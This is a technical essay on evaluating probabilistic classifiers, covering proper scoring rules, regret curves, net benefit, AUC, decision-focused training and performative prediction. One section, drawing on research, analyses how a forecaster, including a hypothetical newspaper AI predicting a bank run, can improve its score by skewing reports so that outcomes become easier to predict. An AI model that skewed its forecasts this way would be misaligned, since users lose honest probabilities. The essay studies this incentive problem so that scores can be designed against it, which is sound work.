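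Harrell points out that the best decision is often to get more data, or to start with a low dose and reconsider. This is his reply to some doctors who argue that they may as well have a yes/no classifier, since they have to make a yes/no decision in the end. If a yes/no choice is unavoidable, Harrell wants it made at the point of care, where people know what is at stake.

Many users can't state their costs. Wynants and colleagues note that reliable figures are rarely available and may not transfer to another place or time. Richardson points out in *Predictability and economic value* that the cost-loss model assumes users can put a number on the consequences and are indifferent to risk. Costs can also depend on earlier events. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* allows for losses that build on one another and for users who lose trust after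 repeated false alarms, and finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on the assumptions about compounding.

A label doesn't avoid this problem, because every cutoff implies a cost ratio. Users can often give a rough range by saying how many false alarms they would accept to find one event, and that may be enough. In the recalibrated running example, anyone who considers a miss more than nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on everyone, whether the true figure is 10 or 50. A user whose range runs from 5 to 15 has a difficult choice only about the 600 people with a predicted probability of 0.10.

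The argument for separation is weakest when the inputs make the outcome nearly certain. Harrell accepts classifiers for tasks such as recognising printed characters, which have one right answer and give almost the same result when repeated. If every calibrated probability is below 0.001 or above 0.999, a label cut at 0.5 leads to the same action as the probability unless one kind of error is at least 999 times as harmful as the other. The probability matters more for a smudged character at 0.60, because the user may want a person to check it.

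## What each evaluation metric assumes about later decisions

A developer who publishes probabilities so that users can apply their own thresholds still has to choose which model to publish. Most developers choose using a single number, such as the Brier score or the AUC. But users who care more about false positives can prefer a different model from users who care more about false negatives, so choosing by any single number gives some users' preferences more weight than others'. For proper scores, a formula gives each user's weight.

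### A proper score as an average over users

Let c be a user's cost ratio, and scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The user acts whenever the forecast is above c. Correct decisions cost nothing, so the user's average regret is

R(c) = c × (share of cases that are false alarms) + (1 − c) × (share that are misses).

Now give each cost ratio a weight w(c), and consider a single case with forecast p. If the event occurs, the users with cost ratios above p failed to act, and each loses 1 − c. If it does not occur, the users with cost ratios below p acted needlessly, and each loses c. The weighted total is

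∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc for an event, and ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc for a non-event.

This total is a proper score for any nonnegative weights, because every user minimizes expected loss by acting on the true probability.

The converse takes only a little more work. Let S₁(p) and S₀(p) be the scores that a smooth proper rule gives to an event and a non-event. When the true probability is p, reporting p minimises the expected score, so the slope there must be zero:

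p S₁′(p) + (1 − p) S₀′(p) = 0.

It follows that S₀′(p)/p equals −S₁′(p)/(1 − p). If w(p) denotes this common value, then S₀′(p) = p w(p) and S₁′(p) = −(1 − p) w(p). Integrating these slopes gives the two totals above, up to constants that don't depend on the forecast. Buja and colleagues credit the smooth version to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and the most general version, which allows weight on single points, to Schervish in 1989.

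| Metric | Weight on cost ratio c | Score for an event | Score for a non-event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 everywhere | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |
| Error rate (1 − accuracy) | 2, all of it at c = 0.5 | 1 if p is below 0.5 | 1 if p is above 0.5 |

In the running example, the original forecasts of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90 give

- R(c) = 0.79c for cost ratios below 0.05
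- R(c) = 0.06 + 0.19c from 0.05 to 0.30
- R(c) = 0.15 − 0.11c from 0.30 to 0.90
- R(c) = 0.21(1 − c) above 0.90.

The area under this curve is 0.07575, half the Brier score of 0.1515. The curve's height at 0.5 is 0.095, half the error rate of 0.19. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the Brier result without the factor of 2, although the paper's proof contains it. The omission does not change how models rank.

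The Brier score puts half its weight on cost ratios between 0.25 and 0.75, where neither error is more than three times as bad as the other. Log loss puts far more weight on users with cost ratios near 0 or 1. Its weight between 0.001 and 0.01 totals 2.3, slightly more than the 2.2 between 0.25 and 0.75. However, a user with a cost ratio near 0 loses very little from each false alarm, so the total loss can still be finite.

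### When one model is better for everyone

A plot of R(c) against c is called a Murphy curve, after Allan Murphy. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, use a version in which the two costs add up to 2. With this scaling, the area under the curve equals the Brier score, so they call it the Brier curve.

The table compares points on four Murphy curves. The two-group classifier, which forecasts either 0.15 or 0.45, is the calibrated alternative from the earlier comparison of scores.

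| Cost ratio | Original forecasts | Recalibrated forecasts | Two-group classifier | Base rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 73 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.20 | 98 | 98 | 118 | 158 |
| 0.40 | 106 | 106 | 116 | 126 |
| 0.50 | 95 | 95 | 105 | 105 |
| 0.75 | 68 | 53 | 53 | 53 |

*Regret per 1,000 cases, with the costs of a miss and a false alarm adding up to 1.*

The recalibrated forecasts never have higher regret than any of the others, at these cost ratios or in between. Every user therefore does at least as well with them, and every proper score ranks them first or tied for first. Conversely, if a model is at least as good as another under every proper score, its regret curve can't be higher at any cost ratio, because one of those scores puts all its weight on that ratio.

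This also covers users with more than two actions, since the loss of anyone who trusts the forecast and picks the best action is a proper score. For example, the earlier user who could take a mild precaution switches from doing nothing to the precaution at a forecast probability of 0.053, and from the precaution to full treatment at 0.896. Their loss is 0.94 times the regret at the lower threshold plus 1.06 times the regret at the upper one. For the original forecasts, this comes to 120 per 1,000 cases, the same total as before.

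The curves of the original and two-group classifiers cross. The two-group classifier is better for cost ratios from 0.05 to 0.10 and from 0.60 to 0.90, and the original is at least as good everywhere else. Their Brier scores are equal only because these differences cancel when all cost ratios are weighted equally. Deciding which classifier is better requires some view about who the users are, however much data is available.

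Curves from a finite test set can also cross by chance. At a cost ratio of 0.75, the original forecasts cost 15 more per 1,000 cases than the recalibrated ones, with a standard error of about 5.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually plot a different quantity. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006, and its vertical axis is net benefit:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false alarms × c/(1 − c).

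At a threshold of 0.20, a false alarm is a quarter as bad as a miss. Using the original forecasts, this user acts on 400 of the 1,000 people, of whom 150 have the event, so the net benefit is 0.150 − 0.250 × 0.25 = 0.0875. This is equivalent to finding 87.5 events per 1,000 people with no false alarms. The net benefit is 0.0125 for acting on everyone and zero for acting on nobody.

A decision curve plots the model's net benefit alongside that of acting on everyone and acting on no one, which makes it easy to spot a model that does worse than one of these simple policies. For the user to whom a miss is 12 times as bad as a false alarm, the original forecasts have a net benefit of 0.129, lower than the 0.144 from acting on everyone.

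Flores and colleagues show that net benefit is the base rate minus R(c)/(1 − c), so at any one threshold it ranks models as regret does. The two differ when averaged over thresholds, because net benefit fixes the value of finding an event at 1 for every user. They object that prostate cancer patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree on how bad the side effects of treatment are. A patient who minds the side effects more also gains less from a correct treatment, and R(c) allows for this by setting the loss from a miss at 1 − c. Their argument assumes that treatment is equally burdensome for people who do and don't need it, which they list as a limitation.

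### Leaving out implausible users

In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score is unsuitable for judging clinical usefulness because it averages over thresholds no clinician would use. Their simulations include two tests for a disease that 20 percent of patients have. Per 1,000 patients, a highly sensitive test misses 10 cases and gives 400 false positives, while a highly specific one misses 100 cases and gives 40 false positives.

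| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at 5 percent | Twice the average regret, 5 to 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Assume nobody is ill | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 5 percent risk should choose the sensitive test, but that test has a worse Brier score than assuming that nobody is ill. This is partly because the tests give labels, and the Brier score treats a positive label as a forecast of 100 percent, although only 32 percent of the sensitive test's positive results are correct. Replacing the labels with observed frequencies improves its Brier score to 0.139, which is better than the 0.160 from giving everyone the base rate. The specific test still scores better, at 0.117, so the objection to the Brier score's weights still applies.

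The last column of the table is the reply from Flores and colleagues, who keep the average but restrict it to plausible cost ratios. To average regret over cost ratios from a to b, replace every forecast below a with a and every forecast above b with b. They call this clipping. Then

average regret = [average of (y − clipped p)² − average of (y − clipped y)²] / (2(b − a)).

The printed formula again leaves out the 2. In the simulation, this bounded score ranked the eight tests in almost the same order as net benefit at 5 percent. The exception was treating everyone, which does well at 5 percent but has no net benefit at 20 percent.

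The bounded score also distinguishes the two classifiers with equal Brier scores. For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20, the original forecasts have an average regret of 0.084 and the two-group classifier has 0.092. The ranking reverses between 0.60 and 0.90, where the original forecasts have 0.068 and the two-group classifier has 0.053. But restricting the range makes the score proper rather than strictly proper. With a lower limit of 0.05, for example, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.04 get the same score.

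Flores and colleagues tried the method on models of breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, and recommended risk thresholds for offering it range from 1.66 to 3 percent. One model, trained with an internal threshold of 2 percent, had the worst overall Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the three others. Within the recommended range, it had the best bounded Brier score, about 18 percent lower than theirs. This is only one dataset, but it shows that people who choose models by a conventional score can reject the one most useful for their decision.

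As an alternative to a sharp interval, Buja and colleagues use weights shaped like a Beta distribution, proportional to c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1). Setting both parameters to 0 gives log loss, setting both to 1 gives the Brier score up to a constant, and raising both together moves the score towards accuracy. With α = 1 and β = 3, the mean of the distribution is 0.25. Flores and colleagues prefer an interval because a Beta distribution also requires the expert to say how spread out the cost ratios are, which few clinicians could do.

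### Quotas

All of this assumes that users can act on everyone above their threshold. A hospital with 100 intensive-care beds can't. If it fills every bed, and TP of the 100 patients have the event, the total cost in the running example is

c × (100 − TP) + (1 − c) × (210 − TP) = 100c + 210(1 − c) − TP.

Only the number of true positives depends on the model, so the hospital should choose the model that finds the most events, whatever its cost ratio. Calibration doesn't matter, because the original and recalibrated forecasts pick the same 100 people. This holds only if at least 100 people would benefit from a bed. Flores and colleagues therefore sort metrics by whether a quota links the decisions and whether the threshold or quota is known when someone selects the model.

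| | Independent decisions | Fixed number of positives |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit; accuracy if the errors are equally bad | Precision or recall among the top K cases |

They then used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify the metrics used in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Among papers with two-class classifiers, 55.8 percent at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3 percent at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8 percent reported AUC and 33.6 percent reported accuracy. Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15 percent of papers, and in fewer than 5 percent at ICML.

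Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly use metrics that don't fit their applications. The counts seem reasonable, since a stronger model gave similar results and people who checked a few papers found the results mostly right. The claim about fit is weaker because it depends on most applications involving independent decisions with uncertain thresholds. The stronger model's answers suggested that most decisions were independent, but the team left that classification out of its summary because it required more complex reasoning.

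### Does AUC let the model set the costs?

AUC suits varying quotas, but researchers often use it to compare models for independent decisions. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that this use has a serious flaw. For a calibrated model with base rate b,

AUC = 1 − (average of R(c)) / (2b(1 − b)),

where the average uses the model's own forecasts as the cost ratios. For the recalibrated forecasts in the running example, 60 percent of the weight goes to users at 0.10, 30 percent to users at 0.30 and 10 percent to users at 0.60. The average regret is 0.0909, which gives the AUC of 0.73. For the two-group classifier, 80 percent of the weight goes to users at 0.15 and 20 percent to users at 0.45, and its AUC is 0.64. The comparison judges each model by a different set of users. But how bad a missed cancer is can't depend on which model the hospital buys.

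Hand's alternative, the H measure, fixes the weights in advance and assumes that each user finds the best threshold for the model. Hand first recommended weights that peak at a cost ratio of 0.5. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, replaced them with a Beta distribution whose peak depends on how common each class is. With a base rate of 0.21, the new weights peak at 0.21. This assumes that rarer events are worse to miss, which is often but not always true.

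Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defended AUC by changing how the user sets the threshold. If the user picks a random case and uses its score as the threshold, the expected loss over all cost ratios is a straight-line function of AUC, and the weights no longer depend on the model. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a similar result for a less arbitrary rule, in which a user with cost ratio c acts on the top 1 − c of cases. With costs that add up to 2, the expected loss is then

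b(1 − b)(1 − 2 × AUC) + 1/3.

The mathematics resolves Hand's charge of incoherence, but few users with good probabilities should follow the rule. Under it, someone with a cost ratio of 0.20 would act on 80 percent of cases, even if the event were very rare and the ranking perfect. Following the rule in the running example gives an expected loss of 0.258. Comparing the original forecasts with each user's cost ratio gives 0.1515 on the same scale, and even using the base rate as the forecast for every case gives 0.166.

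The rule makes more sense when the ranking is good and the probabilities are bad. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two models on the same data:

| How users set the threshold | Expected loss, model A | Expected loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At their cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By the share of cases to act on | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the best threshold in hindsight | 0.095 | 0.209 |

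Model A ranks cases better, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.67, but its probabilities are poor. B is the better choice for users who take the probabilities at face value, and A for those who use only the ranking. The last row shows what perfect monotone recalibration of A could achieve, which is a good reason to try recalibrating A before choosing either of the other rules. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend the Brier score for models with reliable probabilities and AUC when there is too little data to find good thresholds.

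### Can a metric rank models by usefulness?

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) generalize this reasoning into a test in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They call a metric decision-aligned for a family of decisions if it ranks forecasts exactly as their average usefulness across those decisions does, for some fixed weighting of the decisions. For users with two actions, the Brier score, log loss and accuracy meet this definition, with the weights derived above.

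No choice of weights makes expected calibration error (ECE) a measure of users' losses. A user's total loss is a sum over cases, so whether changing one forecast helps the user doesn't depend on the forecasts for other cases, but whether the change improves ECE can. Suppose one person has the event and another does not, and consider lowering the first person's forecast from 0.9 to 0.5. If the other forecast is 0.1, ECE computed at exact forecast values rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the other forecast is 0.5, ECE falls from 0.3 to 0, because the two people now form one perfectly calibrated group. Either way, the change helps no user and hurts those with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9.

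This does not contradict Hu and Wu's bounds, because those compare a model only with a recalibrated version of itself.

Schneider and colleagues also criticise the metrics that pass. They call the weights of all three "pathological" because log loss's weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, the Brier score's equal weights reflect no knowledge of the decision, and accuracy allows only one cost ratio. The word seems too strong for the Brier score. Equal weights are a poor choice for a biopsy, where doctors know that a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but they are less obviously wrong for a benchmark whose future users could be anyone.

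They propose the prior-weighted utility metric, which averages the loss for a given type of decision over a plausible distribution of costs. With two actions, this is a proper score with deliberately chosen weights. They define similar metrics for choosing the top k cases and for deciding when to abstain from predicting a quantity. For top-k selection, they prove that none of the usual metrics they studied is decision-aligned.

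They tested ten classifiers and ten regression models on five datasets each, and compared each metric's ranking of the models with their ranking by actual usefulness. The new metrics agreed best with the decisions they were built for. This was nearly guaranteed, because the same kinds of decision defined both the metrics and the test.

A case study of a wind-farm operator is a harder test because its payoffs came from an electricity market rather than the assumed costs. The operator bids a day ahead and pays a penalty if production differs from the bid. Schneider and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to compare each metric's ranking of models with their ranking by payoff. The median was 0.16 for both new metrics, −0.16 for log loss and −0.24 for ECE. Assuming no ties, a tau of 0.16 means that the metric ranks about 58 percent of pairs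 of models correctly, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The middle 90 percent of results for each new metric also included zero. Schneider and colleagues report more reliable agreement in two studies of lending, even where the real costs were far from the assumed ones. The evidence against using ECE to choose models is therefore stronger than the evidence for using the new metrics in unfamiliar markets.

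### Choosing the weights

*Minimal Superior Penalties*, by Ahmadian (2026), uses "decision-aware" differently, to describe a metric that scores every forecast with the correct top class better than every forecast with a wrong one. With three or more classes, the Brier score lacks this property. If the forecast is 0.51, 0.49 and 0 and the second class occurs, the score summed over the classes is 0.52, while some correctly classified forecasts score 0.65, which is worse because lower scores are better. Ahmadian proves that, for K classes, adding any fixed penalty above 1/2 − 1/K for each wrong label solves this. For three classes, that threshold is about 0.17, a quarter of the penalty used in earlier work.

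With two classes, the required penalty is zero. Adding one would put extra weight on a cost ratio of 0.5, since the error rate is twice the regret at that point. The method therefore accounts for only one decision, choosing the most likely class when all errors are equally bad, and it does not include a user's costs. In Ahmadian's experiments, larger penalties tended to select models with better labels in four settings with ten classes, but the improvement was not distinguishable from noise, and it did not appear in a fifth setting with 47 classes.

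Choosing weights brings decisions back into evaluation. Restricting the average to cost ratios between 0.05 and 0.20 assumes that users with a cost ratio of 0.50 don't matter for this model, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that modellers have the knowledge or authority to judge that. Using the Brier score also involves a judgement about which users matter, because it gives those with cost ratios between 0.05 and 0.20 only 15 percent of the weight, whether or not the person reporting it has thought about them.

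Choosing weights is also a much weaker commitment than building a threshold into the model. The weights affect which model the developer selects, but that model still reports probabilities, so a user outside the expected range can apply any threshold to them. If the weights are positive everywhere, reporting honest probabilities remains the only way to get the best expected score. A hospital that knows its patients can set the range itself, and a developer with unknown users can publish the whole Murphy curve so each user can read the regret at their own cost ratio. Where one curve is never above the other, as with the recalibrated and original forecasts, nobody has to choose weights.

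## Where separating prediction from decision fails

The case for publishing probabilities and leaving the threshold to users depends on the model being able to learn those probabilities. A model that is too simple can't learn them, and its errors may hurt some users but not others.

Suppose three equally large groups score 0, 1 and 2 on a test, and their true probabilities of the event are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. If the model has to be a straight line, the one with the lowest expected Brier score forecasts 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows two users' losses with 100 people in each group. The first user loses 4 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.2. The second loses 1 for either error, which gives a threshold of 0.5.

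| Forecasts | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Cost, threshold 0.2 | Cost, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 110 | 50 |
| Best line | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 160 | 50 |
| Line lowered by 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 110 | 90 |
| Best line, recalibrated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 110 | 50 |

The best-fitting line leads the first user to act on the middle group, which increases that user's loss by 50. Lowering the line by 0.2 prevents this error, but the second user then stops acting on the third group, which increases the second user's loss by 40. The first user should still prefer the lowered line, even though it is further from the true probabilities.

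Lowering the line to suit the first user is a crude form of decision-focused training, which chooses a model's parameters to minimize the loss from the resulting decisions. Recalibration is better here because it helps both users. It works because the line gives each group a different output, so we can use held-out data to estimate the right probability for each group.

Recalibration would not help if the true probabilities were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The best line is flat at 0.3, which is already calibrated, and the first user acts on everyone and loses 210. A line trained on this user's costs could slope upwards and cross 0.2 between the first two groups, so the user would skip the first group and lose 160. Acting on the middle group alone would lose only 110, but that requires a model whose predictions can rise and then fall.

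### Training on the cost of decisions

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) developed this kind of training for problems such as choosing the quickest route from predicted travel times. For routes, the loss is the actual travel time on the route predicted to be quickest, minus the actual travel time on the best route. Suppose two roads take 10 and 12 minutes. If the model predicts 30 and 31 minutes, the errors are large but the loss is zero, because the driver still takes the first road. If it predicts 11.5 and 11 minutes, the errors are much smaller, but the driver takes the second road and the loss is 2 minutes.

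For a yes/no decision, this loss is the user's regret, a proper score with all its weight on one cost ratio. It is hard to minimise because most small changes to a prediction leave the decision unchanged, while a few change it abruptly. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a convex substitute called SPO+. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, give conditions under which a model that does well on the substitute also makes good decisions. ("Calibration" here means the link between the two losses, not calibrated probabilities.) Ties are another difficulty, because a model could predict that every option is equally good. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026), which also uses SPO+, describes a variant of the original loss that handles ties so that training does not favour such predictions.

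In experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that their method could significantly improve decisions, especially when the model could not represent the truth. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in earlier work, including methods by Donti, Wilder and their colleagues that differentiate the decision loss directly. It also proves that the advantage reverses when the model family includes the truth and there is enough data.

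Their comparison covers three methods. The first fits the model by maximum likelihood and then optimises the decision. The second fits the model to minimise the loss from the decisions it leads to. The third uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest loss on past data. With a correct model family, the first method has the least regret and the third the most. With a wrong family, the order reverses.

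When the family is correct, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n for all three methods, where n is the sample size, so in large samples they differ only by a constant factor. Regret grows roughly with the square of the errors in the estimated parameters, and maximum likelihood makes those errors as small as possible in large samples. Estimating first therefore has average regret no higher than the other two methods, and it is at least as likely as they are to keep regret below any given threshold.

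The proof applies to smooth problems, such as how many newspapers to stock, and not directly to yes/no decisions. But Elmachtoub and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hu and others that estimating first can converge much faster in problems with linear costs. A similar advantage is also plausible for classifiers, because a loss based on one threshold, like accuracy, ignores how far each forecast is from the threshold.

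Decision-focused training therefore makes most sense for a single user with stable, known costs who has to use a simple model. Other users shouldn't treat that model's outputs as probabilities. If a more flexible model is available, training it with a proper score and recalibrating it is the better first attempt.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Proper scores also assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Suppose that publishing a forecast p of a petrol shortage makes some drivers fill their tanks early, so that the probability of a shortage becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. Only a forecast of 0.4 matches the resulting probability, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

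Reporting 0 gives a better expected score, 0.20, because it reduces the probability of a shortage to 0.2. The forecast's error adds 0.04 to the score, but the uncertainty of the outcome falls from 0.24 to 0.16. In this example the expected score is 0.2 + 0.1p, so the forecaster always gains by reporting a lower number.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions "performative" if they influence their own targets. For example, a bank that considers a loan applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the outcomes that follow from using it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the outcomes that follow from its own use. In the shortage example, the stable forecast is 0.4 and the optimal one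 is 0.

Ordinary retraining leads towards the stable forecast. If the first forecast is 0, shortages occur 20 percent of the time, so the next forecast is 0.2. Later forecasts are 0.3, then 0.35, and continue towards 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Otherwise it may never converge. If the probability of the event were 1 − p, a forecast of 0.2 would lead to 0.8, then back to 0.2, even though 0.5 would be stable.

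A forecast that influences the outcome is self-consistent if it equals the probability of the event once the forecast has been made. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails to make forecasters report a self-consistent probability for some kinds of influence, even when only one forecast is self-consistent. If the influence is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent.

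This happens because a small misreport barely worsens the expected score. Reporting 0.39 instead of 0.40 in the shortage example makes the forecast wrong by 0.005, which adds 0.000025 to the expected score, but it makes the outcome slightly more predictable, which lowers the score by about 0.001. The increase from the error grows with the square of the misreport, while the reduction from influencing the outcome grows in direct proportion to it.

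The size of the error depends on the convex function G behind the scoring rule. If q is the event's probability after the forecast and q′ is the rate at which it changes with the forecast, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − q = q′ × G′(p)/G″(p).

For the Brier score, G′(p)/G″(p) equals p − ½, so the error is at most half the rate of influence. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points changes the event's probability by at most one point, the best report is within five points of the truth.

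A rule with a smaller ratio G′/G″ allows less dishonesty. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule with G′(p) = e^(50p), for which the best report in the shortage example is 0.42 and the resulting probability is 0.41. But under this rule, the same small error lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much near a forecast of 0.67 as near 0.50. They prove that for two outcomes, any rule with similarly tight guarantees must have penalties for the same error that vary enormously across forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the gap between the report and the resulting probability arbitrarily small.

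They also simulated 948 random linear influences on five outcomes under the Brier score. The average distance between the reported list of probabilities and the list that resulted from the report was 0.10. The errors can therefore be large in a toy model, but the simulation doesn't measure how strongly real forecasts influence events. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simple rules that discourage manipulation in a narrower model, which has only two outcomes and allows audits.

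Even an honest forecaster may have to choose between several self-consistent forecasts, each of which would be accurate if published. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Publishing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would make that the actual probability of a run. The Brier score gives the same expected result for 10 and 90 percent, although 10 percent is far better for the bank's customers.

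Retraining creates no incentive to choose between self-consistent forecasts, because each update treats the outcomes as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts. The forecast they reach depends on circumstances such as the starting point.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Self-consistent forecasts can still lead to bad decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it better.

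Suppose 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it, while 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive that long either way. If a hospital that treated everyone stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the AUC of a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

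A calibration check would detect the change at first, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for a group in which 20 percent survived. Retraining would lower the prediction to 20 percent. The hospital would still leave those patients untreated, but the model would now look calibrated. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy potentially "a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions that change the outcomes.

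van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment was no use for treatment decisions. If the same forecasts matched the outcomes at both times, using the model did not change those outcomes. A useful model can therefore look worse after deployment. If doctors use it to find and treat people at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people will have one.

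The hospital needed a survival forecast for each possible action. For patients with fast-growing tumours, the forecasts would be 40 percent with radiotherapy and 20 percent without it. For the others, both would be 70 percent. The hospital could use these forecasts to decide whom to treat, but they are harder to obtain, because a hospital that has always treated everyone has no records of untreated patients.

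Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that correct forecasts for each action can exist even when no single forecast would be right. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the predicted probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. A high forecast is then wrong because it leads to distancing, and a low forecast is wrong because it leads to no distancing and many cases. But a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. This condition would fail if people read the forecast and stayed at home before the government acted.

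### Scoring advice that selects the action

Forecasts for each action are difficult to score because only the chosen action's outcome is observed. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which one action succeeds half the time, another succeeds a quarter of the time, and the user picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely claims that the first action succeeds only 20 percent of the time makes the user choose the second, whose outcome is easier to predict. This improves the expected score to 0.19, and the false forecast is never tested because the user doesn't take the first action.

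Decision markets have the same problem. In Robin Hanson's 1999 proposal, traders forecast the result of each possible action, and the market cancels bets on actions that nobody takes. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's current probability of profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks the probability for solar is only 1/3.

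If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar. The expert can then expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has made the worse investment.

Chen and colleagues prove that decision markets can give strict incentives for honesty only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The organiser can then divide the usual score by the probability of the action taken. If a company choosing between two actions takes its preferred one 99 percent of the time, the score is multiplied by 100 when it takes the other. The forecasts for both actions then matter equally in expectation. However, the company must sometimes take an action it believes is worse.

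The company could instead ask one expert to recommend an action and pay the expert according to how good the outcome is. Chen and colleagues show that this works for a broad class of preferences without requiring the company to choose at random, but the company no longer receives a probability for each action.

Boeken and colleagues combine the two approaches by rewarding the forecaster with the user's utility plus a small proper score. In the first example, if a success is worth 1 to the user and the added score is 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), the honest forecaster expects a total reward of 0.65 and the dishonest one 0.41. The added score must be small enough not to outweigh the difference in expected utility between the actions. Rewarding recommendations or utility requires knowing what the user wants, so the forecaster's incentives then depend on the decision.

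Another of their remedies subtracts an estimate of the outcome's own uncertainty from the score, which removes the reward for making events predictable. It does not require knowing the user's utility. In the shortage example, the expected score would be 0 for a forecast of 0.4 and 0.04 for a forecast of 0. Estimating the uncertainty requires at least two outcomes for each action taken after the same forecast. The forecaster also still has no reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes.

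### Deciders with information of their own

Calibrated forecasts can also mislead a user who has information the model doesn't have. In the invented example below, a doctor forms an impression of 400 patients before seeing the model's forecasts.

| Model's forecast | Doctor's impression | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Unlikely | 100 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Likely | 100 | 80 |
| 0.6 | Unlikely | 100 | 60 |
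| 0.6 | Likely | 100 | 60 |

This might happen if the patients with a forecast of 0.6 had a scan that already revealed everything the doctor could find, while the other patients had no such scan. The model is calibrated, and the doctor's impression is also informative, since 70 percent of the patients the doctor calls "likely" have the event, compared with 30 percent of the rest.

If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the threshold is 2/3, and the doctor should treat only the patients in the second row. The total loss is then 160, counting each miss as 1. But the doctor would then treat a patient whose forecast is 0.4 and not one whose forecast is 0.6, despite having the same impression of both. For a doctor who always becomes more willing to treat as the forecast rises, the best option is to treat everyone in the "likely" rows, for a total loss of 180.

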